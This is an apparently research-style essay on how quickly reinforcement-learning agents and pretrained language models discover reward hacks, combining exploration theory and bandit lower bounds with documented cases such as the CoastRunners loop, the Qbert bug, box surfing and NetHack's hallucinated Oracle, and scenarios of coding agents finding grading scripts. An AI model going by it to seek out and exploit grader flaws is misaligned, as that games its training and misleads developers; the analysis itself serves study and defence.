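The probability w depends on how the agent explores. In an example by Wagenmaker and colleagues, the better of two opening actions leads to a side state with only a small probability p, while the worse action always leads there. An agent that tries to keep its regret low mostly takes the better action, so it needs about 1/(pΔ²) episodes to learn what to do in the side state. An agent that accepts low rewards while it explores can take the worse action every time and needs only about 1/Δ² episodes. With p = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, the first agent needs about 100,000 episodes and the second about 100.

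A coding agent could be in the same position if the side state were the directory that holds the grading script. Looking around there takes steps away from the task, so an agent under pressure to score in every episode would seldom do it. Unlike ordinary policy-gradient training, Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm, MOCA, avoids this problem by temporarily replacing the reward. The agent gets 1 for reaching a state it has too little data on and 0 otherwise, until it has learned to go there.

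An exploit can also be rare either because the agent's current policy seldom reaches it or because no policy can reach it often. In the lock, for example, a random agent reaches the last position about once in 275 billion episodes, but an agent with the right policy reaches it every time. Once an agent has found an exploit like this, training can make it happen in every episode. An example of the second kind is a grader that malfunctions in one episode out of 10,000, whatever the agent does, and then gives full marks to anyone who submits an empty file. This exploit adds at most 1/10,000 of the full reward to the average, so a PAC algorithm with any ordinary ε can ignore it. Wagenmaker and colleagues rely on this to keep their bound small, since a state often contributes little to the final reward if no policy can reach it frequently.

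### Many exploits at once

An environment with one loophole often has others, and training can strengthen whichever one the agent finds first. Suppose there are m exploits, each appearing in a rollout with probability p, and that no rollout contains more than one. A rollout then contains an exploit with probability mp, so the first one appears after 1/(mp) rollouts on average.

With 200 exploits at one in a million each, the average wait is 5,000 rollouts instead of a million. At the speed of Deng and colleagues' data, that would take about two and a half GPU-hours instead of 470. If the probabilities differ, they still add up, and the most likely exploits contribute most of the sum. Adding one exploit with a probability of one in a thousand would reduce the average wait to about 830 rollouts, and the original 200 would then make little difference.

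The same arithmetic is discouraging for anyone trying to close loopholes one by one. Closing 100 of the 200 only doubles the wait, to 10,000 rollouts. A developer who looks for loopholes by running the same policy until all 200 have turned up needs

$$\frac1p\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{200}\right)\approx 5.9\text{ million}$$

rollouts on average, more than a thousand times as many as the agent needs for its first.

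Bandit theory has a version of this result that allows for noise. *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2018) studies an agent that has to find any k arms from the top fraction ρ of n arms. Finding the best k arms can take up to ρn/k times as many samples. With 10,000 arms, finding the single best arm can take up to 200 times as many samples as finding any one arm in the top 2%.

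An agent can find a good arm sooner when there are many, but the usual PAC bounds don't reflect this. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) points out that they stay proportional to n, the number of arms, however many are good. A developer who computes a lower bound from the number of options alone could therefore greatly overestimate the time to the first exploit.

### When the location is random

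There is one situation in which every algorithm really is slow. Suppose the exploit is in one of K places, with equal probability, and a failed guess reveals only that this place is empty. Whatever order the agent chooses, its i-th guess is the right one with probability 1/K, so it needs

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+K}{K}=\frac{K+1}{2}$$

guesses on average. Repeating a guess only makes this worse.

A worst-case lower bound guarantees only that each algorithm has some environment in which it does badly, and that environment can differ between algorithms. Drawing the environment at random removes this dependence on the algorithm. For example, if a grader gives full marks to any answer that contains a random six-digit code, every agent without other information needs at least 500,000 guesses on average, which is why developers can use secrets as a defense. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use the same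 method in their regret proof. They show that the average regret over all possible locations of the good choice is large, so the regret at the worst location must be at least as large. Their bound therefore also holds on average for an environment drawn at random from their collection.

The result needs both conditions. If the grader also reported how many leading digits were correct, an agent could find the code one digit at a time, and 60 guesses would be enough. The locations of real loopholes are also rarely uniform, since programmers tend to put tests in the same few folders and give them similar names.

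Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, analyzed the uneven case. The best strategy is to guess in order of decreasing probability. If p₁ is the largest probability, p₂ the next and so on, the average number of guesses is

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_i i\,p_i .$$

Suppose ten obvious codes such as 123456 share half of the probability equally, and the other 999,990 codes share the rest. The average falls only to about 250,000 guesses, but the agent succeeds within ten guesses half the time.

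The average can be even more misleading. Malone and Sullivan, in *Guesswork is not a substitute for Entropy*, describe distributions in which the first guess is almost always right but the average is still large. For example, if one code has a probability of 99.9% and the other 999,999 share the remaining 0.1%, the average is 501 guesses. They mention an alternative measure, the number of guesses needed to succeed with a given probability. This measure is closer to what a developer needs to know about a training run of fixed length.

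Massey also related the average to the *entropy* h of the distribution, which measures in bits how widely the probability is spread. If h is at least 2, the best strategy needs at least ¼ · 2ʰ + 1 guesses on average. For a million equally likely codes, this bound is about 250,000. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) improves it by a factor of 4/e to about 368,000, still below the true average of 500,000. For the distribution with ten obvious codes, the entropy is 12.6 bits and Massey's bound is only about 1,600 guesses, while the true average is 250,000. Massey also proved that entropy gives no useful upper bound, since the average can be arbitrarily large even when the entropy is close to zero. High entropy ensures a long search on average, but an early guess can still be correct by luck.

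Clues also help. *Guessing with a Bit of Help* (2018) describes a result by Arikan that information correlated with the answer reduces the number of guesses if the guesser ranks the options by their probability given that information. An error message containing the path of the grading script would be such a clue.

Guessing in the best order requires a record of past guesses, which ordinary language-model training doesn't keep. Suppose instead that a model draws each guess at random, with the same probabilities that govern where the exploit is. If the exploit is in place i, the average wait is 1/pᵢ guesses, so the overall average is Σ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ) = K, however uneven the distribution is. For the six-digit code, K is a million. But with the ten obvious codes, half of the time the exploit is a code that the model guesses with probability 1/20, and the average wait is then 20 guesses.

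### Agents that keep trying everything

Some agents are certain to find any exploit that remains available, given unlimited time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that act forever without resets, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* in the strong sense if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that is still achievable from its current position.

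Cohen and colleagues proved that if a recognizable situation keeps recurring, such an agent will carry out every computable course of action of fixed length from that situation infinitely many times. They assumed that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever.

The argument compares two environments, much like the change-of-measure proofs for bandits. Suppose the agent opens a certain file a hundred times, gets nothing for it and never opens it again. A second environment is identical until the 101st opening, which brings maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment it misses the maximal reward at every later step, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

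It follows that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities that have a fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with the agent's own destruction, but the theorem covers any event, including the first use of an exploit. To keep such an agent from using an exploit, the developer has to remove the exploit or make it inaccessible. However, the theorem gives no rate, so it would hold no matter how long discovery took.

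Many learning methods aren't asymptotically optimal in this sense. Cohen and colleagues note that ε-greedy exploration can fail if its rate falls as 1/t and the relevant opportunity arises only at exponentially rare times. Even an ideal Bayesian agent may stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has a 50% chance of always giving 0, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is better than never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and further attempts are no longer worth the lost reward. If the second action were an exploit that became available at step 200, this agent would never find it.

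## Games with rare rewards and games with accidental exploits

Video games provide most of the evidence on how long agents with no prior knowledge of language or the world take to find a rare reward. In some games, agents played for the equivalent of weeks without reaching a goal that any human player would recognize, while in others they found exploits the designers had never noticed.

### Montezuma's Revenge

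In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a series of chambers. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder and a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. None of these moves earns points. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps.

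In 2015 DeepMind published results for its deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image. It matched or beat human testers on many of them but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after about 38 days' worth of play. DQN explored with the ε-greedy method, so before its first reward it behaved much like the random agent on the combination lock.

Theory recommends counting how often the agent has visited each state and paying it a bonus for the rarely visited ones. A game produces so many different screens that most appear only once, which makes a plain count useless. Bellemare and colleagues proposed a substitute, the *pseudo-count*, in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). A statistical model estimates the probability of each screen from the screens so far. Let ρ be its estimate for a screen x, and ρ′ its estimate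 right after it has trained on x once more. If x had appeared N times among n screens, a model that simply counted would give N/n and then (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives

$$\hat N(x)=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

A screen whose estimate rises from 1% to 1.09% has a pseudo-count of about 11, even if that exact screen has never appeared. The agent gets a bonus that shrinks as the pseudo-count grows. With this method, Bellemare and colleagues' agent scored 6,600 and found about half of the 24 rooms on the game's first level. A variant from *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses a neural network as the statistical model, scored 3,705.5. Salimans and Chen, who list both scores, caution that they aren't strictly comparable because researchers add different amounts of noise to their agents' actions.

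Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a prediction error as the bonus instead of a count. One neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent has seen to predict that list. Its error is small for familiar kinds of screen and large for new ones, so new screens earn a larger bonus. Agents that received only this bonus found more than half of the rooms. When agents were also rewarded for points, the best one often found 22 of the 24 rooms and scored higher than the average human player.

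Most of Burda and colleagues' runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, which is about a year of continuous play. In that time an agent makes about 490 million decisions, so at Salimans and Chen's rate even random play would have reached a reward about a thousand times. With that much experience, the main obstacle is finding the later rewards rather than the first. The rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and each one requires another search.

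An exploration bonus is also a proxy reward, and agents can exploit it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes, describes an agent that played Pokémon Red and received a reward for every new-looking screen. It left the first house quickly, then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Its developer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

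Salimans and Chen avoided most of the search by using one recorded game, worth 71,500 points. They started training episodes near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of attempts did as well as the recording from there, they moved the starting point back a little, until the agent could play from the beginning. On a lock with two choices at each of N positions, this reduces the search from about 2ᴺ steps to about N², or from a million to 400 for N = 20. The agent trained on about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play, and scored 74,500, partly by making use of a key that reappears after some time. Salimans and Chen hadn't known that the key did this.

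Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't need a recording. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one by restoring the saved state of the game, and takes random actions from there. Random play then only has to reach the next new situation, not cover the whole route from the start. Afterwards, Salimans and Chen's method turns the best recorded games into a policy that can cope with noise. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, and more than 650,000 when the researchers gave it some information about the game. If there had been an exploit in place of the first key, DQN would have missed it in 2015 and Go-Explore would have found it in 2019.

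### Deep Sea and NetHack

Osband and colleagues built a test version of the same problem called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and drops one row at every step, moving either left or right. The bottom right corner holds a reward of 1, and the agent reaches it only by moving right every time. A random agent needs 2ᴺ episodes on average, about a million for N = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. As with the lock, an agent with a table needs far fewer episodes.

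Unlike a plain lock, Deep Sea gives a small penalty, 0.01/N, for each move to the right. Until the agent finds the treasure, it can learn from its rewards only to move left, so training makes it less likely to find the treasure over time. Training can also make an exploit harder to find if the first steps toward it reduce the agent's reward.

NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster, provides a test on a larger scale. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents on tasks that differ in how deep an agent must go before it gets a reward. When the reward came at the second dungeon level, random network distillation eventually did better than the paper's own method. When the reward came at the third or fourth level, agents trained with random network distillation, or with the task reward alone, never succeeded.

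### Exploits that pay at every step

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

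OpenAI didn't report how many episodes the agent took to learn this behavior, but it was probably easy to find. Hitting one target already earns reward, and turning back toward the others earns a little more. The agent never has to complete a long sequence of unrewarded actions by chance.

The targets were meant to guide the player along the course. DeepMind (2020) points out that such *shaping rewards* can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based reward gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and pays the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If γ is 1, the payments around a closed loop add up to

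$$\bigl(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\bigl(\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr)+\bigl(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_3)\bigr)=0,$$

so an agent can't profit from going in circles. A target that reappears pays again on every lap.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar loop in the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In NetHack, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the goal of the game is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon.

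However, an exploit can be easy to find even when rewards are infrequent. In early StarCraft experiments without shaping rewards, agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well for them. Although the reward came late, agents only had to leave the area to trigger the takeover.

### The Qbert bug

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a harder exploit in the Atari game Qbert, where the player hops between platforms. They used an *evolution strategy*, which explores by changing the policy. At each iteration, the algorithm makes 798 copies of a neural network and adds random noise to the 1.7 million parameters of each. Every copy plays one episode, and a weighted average of the 50 best becomes the next network. The noise stays the same for a whole episode, so a copy can behave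 in a consistently unusual way, which is unlikely when each action is randomized independently.

In one solution, the agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, for a reason Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't identify. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points.

Their results table suggests that this happened in one of three training runs. The final networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 games each. The best network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 games, but those games scored nearly a million points each, which accounts for its average. Networks saved in the first two of the ten hours of training averaged no more than 8,000 points, so the bug was triggered regularly only later. Three runs with another evolution strategy showed no sign of it.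 One success in three runs is weak evidence about how likely the discovery was, since it is compatible with a probability anywhere between about 1% and 91% per run.

Rewards guided the Qbert agent through the first level, which gives points for each new platform. Only the jumps after that level had to succeed by chance. Such rewards can also keep an agent from finding better strategies. In Seaquest, another Atari game, most runs converged on diving to the bottom of the sea and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This scored much more than random play, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues think that small changes to the policy rarely moved the agent away from this strategy.

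### Box surfing after 380 million episodes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports how many episodes agents took to find an exploit. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for using the objects.

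The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and about 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because agents in the simulator can push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them.

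Box surfing is a borderline reward hack because it relies on a flaw in the simulator but achieves the seekers' goal of finding the hiders. The seekers get no reward until they reach the fort, which may explain the additional 270 million episodes. An earlier exploit required much less training. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first version of the space had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever.

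The default training run played 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, so 380 million would take about four days at the same speed. Generating 380 million rollouts at the rate of Deng and colleagues' small language models would take almost 180,000 GPU-hours. A language model might be unable to find an exploit this hard to find by unguided trial and error.

Batch size matters as well as the number of episodes. With half the default batch size, the agents needed only slightly more episodes to learn to lock the ramps, but with a quarter or an eighth of the default, they never learned to. Smaller batches make each update noisier, so the agents in these runs may have failed to learn the right actions even if they sometimes stumbled on them.

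### A hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack experiments also produced an exploit. Their method, Motif, uses a language model to create a reward. The game often displays short messages, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. Klissarov and colleagues trained a small network to predict these choices and used its output as an additional reward. The agent started from scratch and received no input from the language model while it played.

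In the Oracle task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task's own, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time (Dharna and colleagues later reported 40%), but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, then killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached another monster without attacking it. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, and when this one looked like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete.

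An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. Motif's reward had taught its agent to fight and stay alive, and these skills brought it close enough to the exploit to find it by chance. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because the two rewards together produced a behavior that neither produced alone. When they reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the reward changed slightly and the agent learned to go down and look for the real Oracle instead.

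For years, no agent cheated at this task because none was strong enough to reach the exploit, so researchers could have wrongly concluded that the task had none.

### The effective horizon

Worst-case bounds don't distinguish between games with accidental exploits, such as the boat that circles a lagoon, and games with rare rewards, such as the lock that almost never opens. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) develops a measure that does. It applies to deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. If an episode has T steps and the agent has A actions, any algorithm needs about T · Aᵀ/2 steps in the worst case, such as a lock whose positions the agent can't see.

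The measure is based on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At the current step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it plays randomly until the end of the episode, and it repeats this m times to get an average total reward. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. This takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. Let mₖ be the smallest m with which GORP finds the best policy at least half of the time. The *effective horizon* is

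$$H=\min_k\,\bigl(k+\log_A m_k\bigr),$$

so the total can also be written as T²Aᴴ. (This H is not the length of an episode, which Laidlaw and colleagues call T.) If the effective horizon is much smaller than T, exploring at random is far cheaper than the worst case.

Laidlaw and colleagues bound the number of random rollouts needed. If all rewards are nonnegative, it is, up to logarithms, at most the largest value along the best path of

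$$\frac{Q\,V^*}{\Delta^2},$$

where Q is the average total reward after an action and k − 1 good choices, followed by random play, V\* is the best possible total, and Δ is the difference between the best action's Q and the next best. On a lock, the right first action followed by random play succeeds with probability 1/Aᵀ⁻¹. Both Q and Δ have this value, so the ratio is Aᵀ⁻¹ and the effective horizon is about T. The search is then as hard as in the worst case.

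If every right action earns a reward of 1 instead, a right first action raises the average total reward, and the effective horizon stays small however long the episode is. This remains true if all the rewards arrive at the end, since the average total is the same. The search becomes long when partial progress doesn't increase the total, as on a lock, not simply because the reward is late. An exploit that earns more with each step completed can therefore be easy to find even if the agent sees its score only once per episode.

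To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic MDPs for which they computed every state and transition. It has 67 environments from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen game collection, and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps. Within 5 million steps, DQN found an optimal policy in 117 of the 155 MDPs, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, found one in 95.

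In 104 of 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always picking the action that would give the highest average reward if every later action were random. PPO solved 80 of these (77%) but only 15 of the other 51 (29%). One of the environments is the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions. Its worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The new bound, based on an effective horizon of at most 10.2, is about 180 million steps, and PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

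Across the environments that PPO solved, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound on the number of steps | Rank correlation with PPO's actual number | Median factor between bound and actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T · Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Systematic exploration, S · A · T | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon, T² · Aᴴ | 0.81 | 31 |

The bound for systematic exploration is close in size but hardly helps to predict which environments are harder. It depends on the number of states S and not on where the rewards are, while PPO explores randomly and depends heavily on the rewards' locations. The effective horizon predicts the effect of changing the rewards less accurately. When Laidlaw and colleagues added shaping rewards to the grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

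A developer can't easily calculate the effective horizon of an exploit in a real training environment, because that requires a complete table of states. The measure also doesn't account for generalization, and it describes the search for the best policy, though an agent may settle on an exploit that isn't the best. Still, it suggests that a developer can test a suspected exploit by forcing the agent to take the first step toward it and seeing whether the average reward goes up. If it does, ordinary training has a signal that leads toward the exploit.

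GORP can finish its episodes with any policy, not just random play. A policy that already plays well can considerably shorten the search for an exploit, as happened in Qbert and NetHack.

### Capability thresholds in 2022

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents are more likely to exploit a proxy reward in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, a model of blood glucose, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment.

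For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a highway smoothly. Larger ones stopped the car before it could merge. This kept the average speed high because the cars already on the highway never had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

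Network size was one factor, but true reward also fell when Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely and when they trained a Riverraid agent for longer. With the Riverraid agent, both rewards had risen together at first. With another Riverraid proxy, which rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

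These experiments show that a test run with a small network can miss an exploit that a larger one will use. They compared trained policies, so they don't show how many episodes each network needed to discover its exploit. The networks were tiny by current standards and had no earlier training on traffic or disease, so the thresholds don't apply to pretrained language models.

### A pretrained agent in Minecraft

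Pretraining can make either an exploit or the intended solution easier to reach. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI first trained to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft and then trained with rewards for crafting items. The agent could make an item appear without using any materials by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward function counted this as success, but the item was useless, so the agent never made a wooden pickaxe. Another version, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, did not get stuck this way. The researchers think it was more likely to craft basic tools properly, and so reached the larger rewards that depend on them.

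The hide-and-seek agents started with random behavior and needed hundreds of millions of episodes to find box surfing. A pretrained model that can make a good guess about how a new environment works may need very few episodes.

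## How a pretrained model changes the bound

The random agent on the 20-step lock needed about 1.1 trillion episodes because it chose uniformly among four actions at each step. A language model pretrained on a lot of code starts a programming task with much better guesses, for instance about where the tests are and how to run them. Suppose the agent's initial policy picks the right action with probability 0.5 at each step. It opens the lock with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. If the probability is 0.9 instead, it succeeds in 12% of episodes and needs about 8 episodes on average. At 2,000 rollouts per GPU-hour, the first agent needs about 500 GPU-hours and the second about 15 seconds on one GPU.

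Both figures come from the 1/p rule for the first hit. To derive it, let W be the average number of tries until a response of probability p appears. The first try always costs one, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the agent where it began, so

$$W = 1 + (1-p)\,W \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W=\frac1p .$$

The wait varies a lot around this average. The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1/p tries and about 95% after 3/p tries.

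Even with the prior, the wait grows exponentially with the lock's length. On a lock with 200 positions, an agent that is right 90% of the time at each position needs about 1.4 billion episodes. Its accuracy has to rise to 99% to bring the wait back down to about 7 episodes. A low probability of the right action at a single position can also make the wait long. If the agent on the 20-step lock is right 90% of the time at 19 positions but only once in a thousand at the last, it needs about 7,400 episodes.

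Theorists have turned this arithmetic into lower bounds for language models learning to produce correct answers. Because these learners see only the reward, we can also apply the bounds to reward hacks, but this is an inference, and it holds only where the hack meets the theorem's other assumptions.

### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a learner that starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the pretrained model. It tries to earn a high reward without drifting too far from that policy, so it maximizes

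$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and D_KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number β sets the price of drifting. The best policy for this objective, π\*, multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which π\* raises the probability of any response:

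$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

In the worst case, a learner that finds good responses by sampling has to draw at least on the order of

$$\min\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\,\}$$

responses, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

A prompt with a single hack shows where the two terms come from. Suppose the hack earns 1, every other response earns 0, and the pretrained model produces the hack with probability p. Then

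$$C_{\text{cov}}=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}} .$$

When p is one in a million and the penalty is weak (β = 0.05), the best policy hacks 99.8% of the time. The coefficient is then almost exactly 1/p, because the learner has to find a one-in-a-million response and make it routine. With β = 0.1, the best policy hacks in only about 2% of its responses, and the coefficient falls to about 21,600, close to e¹⁰. The penalty now cancels most of the gain from hacking, so a learner that never finds the hack loses almost nothing. The exponential term therefore caps how much search the objective can require. In training without a penalty, β is zero and the cap is infinite, so it offers no protection.

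### Drawing samples and grading them

The learner draws responses from the model and obtains rewards for them. In ordinary training the number of responses equals the number of rewards, because the grader scores every rollout. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two counts can differ. Their algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus that encourages new kinds of response, and it needs only about d²/ε² · log(1/δ) rewards, no matter how poorly the pretrained model covers good responses. Here d is the number of features that describe a response, and the learner considers only policies that reweight π_ref by the exponential of a linear function of those features.

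Foster and colleagues proved that no such method can reduce the number of samples needed. In their hard case, the pretrained model very rarely produces the one response with a high reward. To find it, a learner must either draw about C_cov responses from the pretrained model, try exponentially many settings (in d) of its d parameters until one happens to favor the hidden response, or grade at least an eighth of all possible responses.

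The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries and a number of samples polynomial in C_cov. It draws many pairs of responses from the pretrained model and queries rewards for a pair only if the two responses differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The features allow only a limited number of new directions, so the number of queries stays bounded even if the learner draws billions of samples.

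If the hidden response is a hack, an expensive grader doesn't necessarily delay its discovery. The algorithm could draw a million rollouts and send only the unusual ones to a human reviewer, and a rare exploit may well be among them. When the grader is a fast script, as in most coding environments, drawing samples takes most of the compute, and the 1/p rule applies directly to the number of samples.

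### Systematic search from a reference policy

A learner that can keep a table of states has less use for a prior. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, gave such a learner full knowledge of a reference policy μ. They measured the quality of μ by a number C\*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often μ does. For C\* of at least 2, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

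$$\frac{H^3 S\,\min\{C^*,A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. This is the earlier bound of SAH³/ε² with the number of actions A replaced by C\* if C\* is smaller.

The hard environment again consists of about HS separate bandit problems. In each, the best arm is always among the first K = min{C\*, A}, and μ chooses uniformly among those K. The learner therefore knows it can ignore the other arms, but it still has to try each of the K because μ gives no information about which is best. In the example with 344 states and 4 actions, a prior with C\* = 2 reduces the bound from 132 million episodes to 66 million. With 50,000 actions, roughly the number of tokens a language model chooses from, a prior with C\* = 10 reduces the bound by a factor of 5,000.

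C\* can be large even if μ picks the right action half of the time. On the 20-step lock, the best policy always reaches the end, while a policy that picks the right action with probability 0.5 at each step reaches it about once in a million episodes, so C\* is about a million. The learner with the table should then ignore μ and test actions systematically, which takes at most 80 episodes. Xie and colleagues proved that either learning only from μ's episodes or ignoring μ is always close to optimal in the worst case.

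Mixing μ with systematic search helps if μ is good only for the first part of an episode. Suppose that on the 20-step lock μ is right 90% of the time for 15 steps and then guesses uniformly. Sampling from μ takes about 5,000 episodes. A learner that follows μ for 15 steps and then searches systematically needs to reach the last five steps at most 16 times, which takes fewer than 80 episodes on average. A coding agent could be in a similar position with an unfamiliar grader, since pretraining would get it to the right directory but wouldn't help it choose what to do there. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't search systematically, so it would take closer to 5,000 episodes.

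### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, derive bounds for policy gradient itself, in a simplified language model that learns only its last layer. Each prompt has a single correct response of N tokens, and there are k possible tokens at each position. Suppose the *base model*, the pretrained model before RL, gives the correct response probability α. A variant of policy gradient can then raise this probability to 1 − ε with about

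$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

reward queries, up to logarithms. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. If the model already succeeds once in a thousand tries, 1/α is 1,000. If it does no better than uniform guessing, 1/α is kᴺ. The authors call a prompt *off-support* in that case, even though the correct response has a positive probability.

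A model usually does well on some prompts and badly on others. To describe the whole set, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the *likelihood quantile* of a base model q, where y\*(x) is the correct response to x:

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\bigl\{\alpha:\;\Pr_x\bigl[q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\bigr]\le\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

The model gives the correct response a probability of about 𝒬(ε) or more on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose that probability is 1% on 95% of the prompts and practically zero on the rest. Then 𝒬(0.1) is 1%, and training can bring the average error down to 10% with a number of queries proportional to 100. But 𝒬(0.01) is practically zero, so reaching an error of 1% may take a number of queries exponential in N. With rewards only for the final result, no algorithm does substantially better in the worst case. Better pretraining on the same data doesn't generally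 help either. If the data has too few examples to reach error ε, the worst-case quantile stays at k⁻ᴺ, and if it has enough, ordinary pretraining reaches that error without RL.

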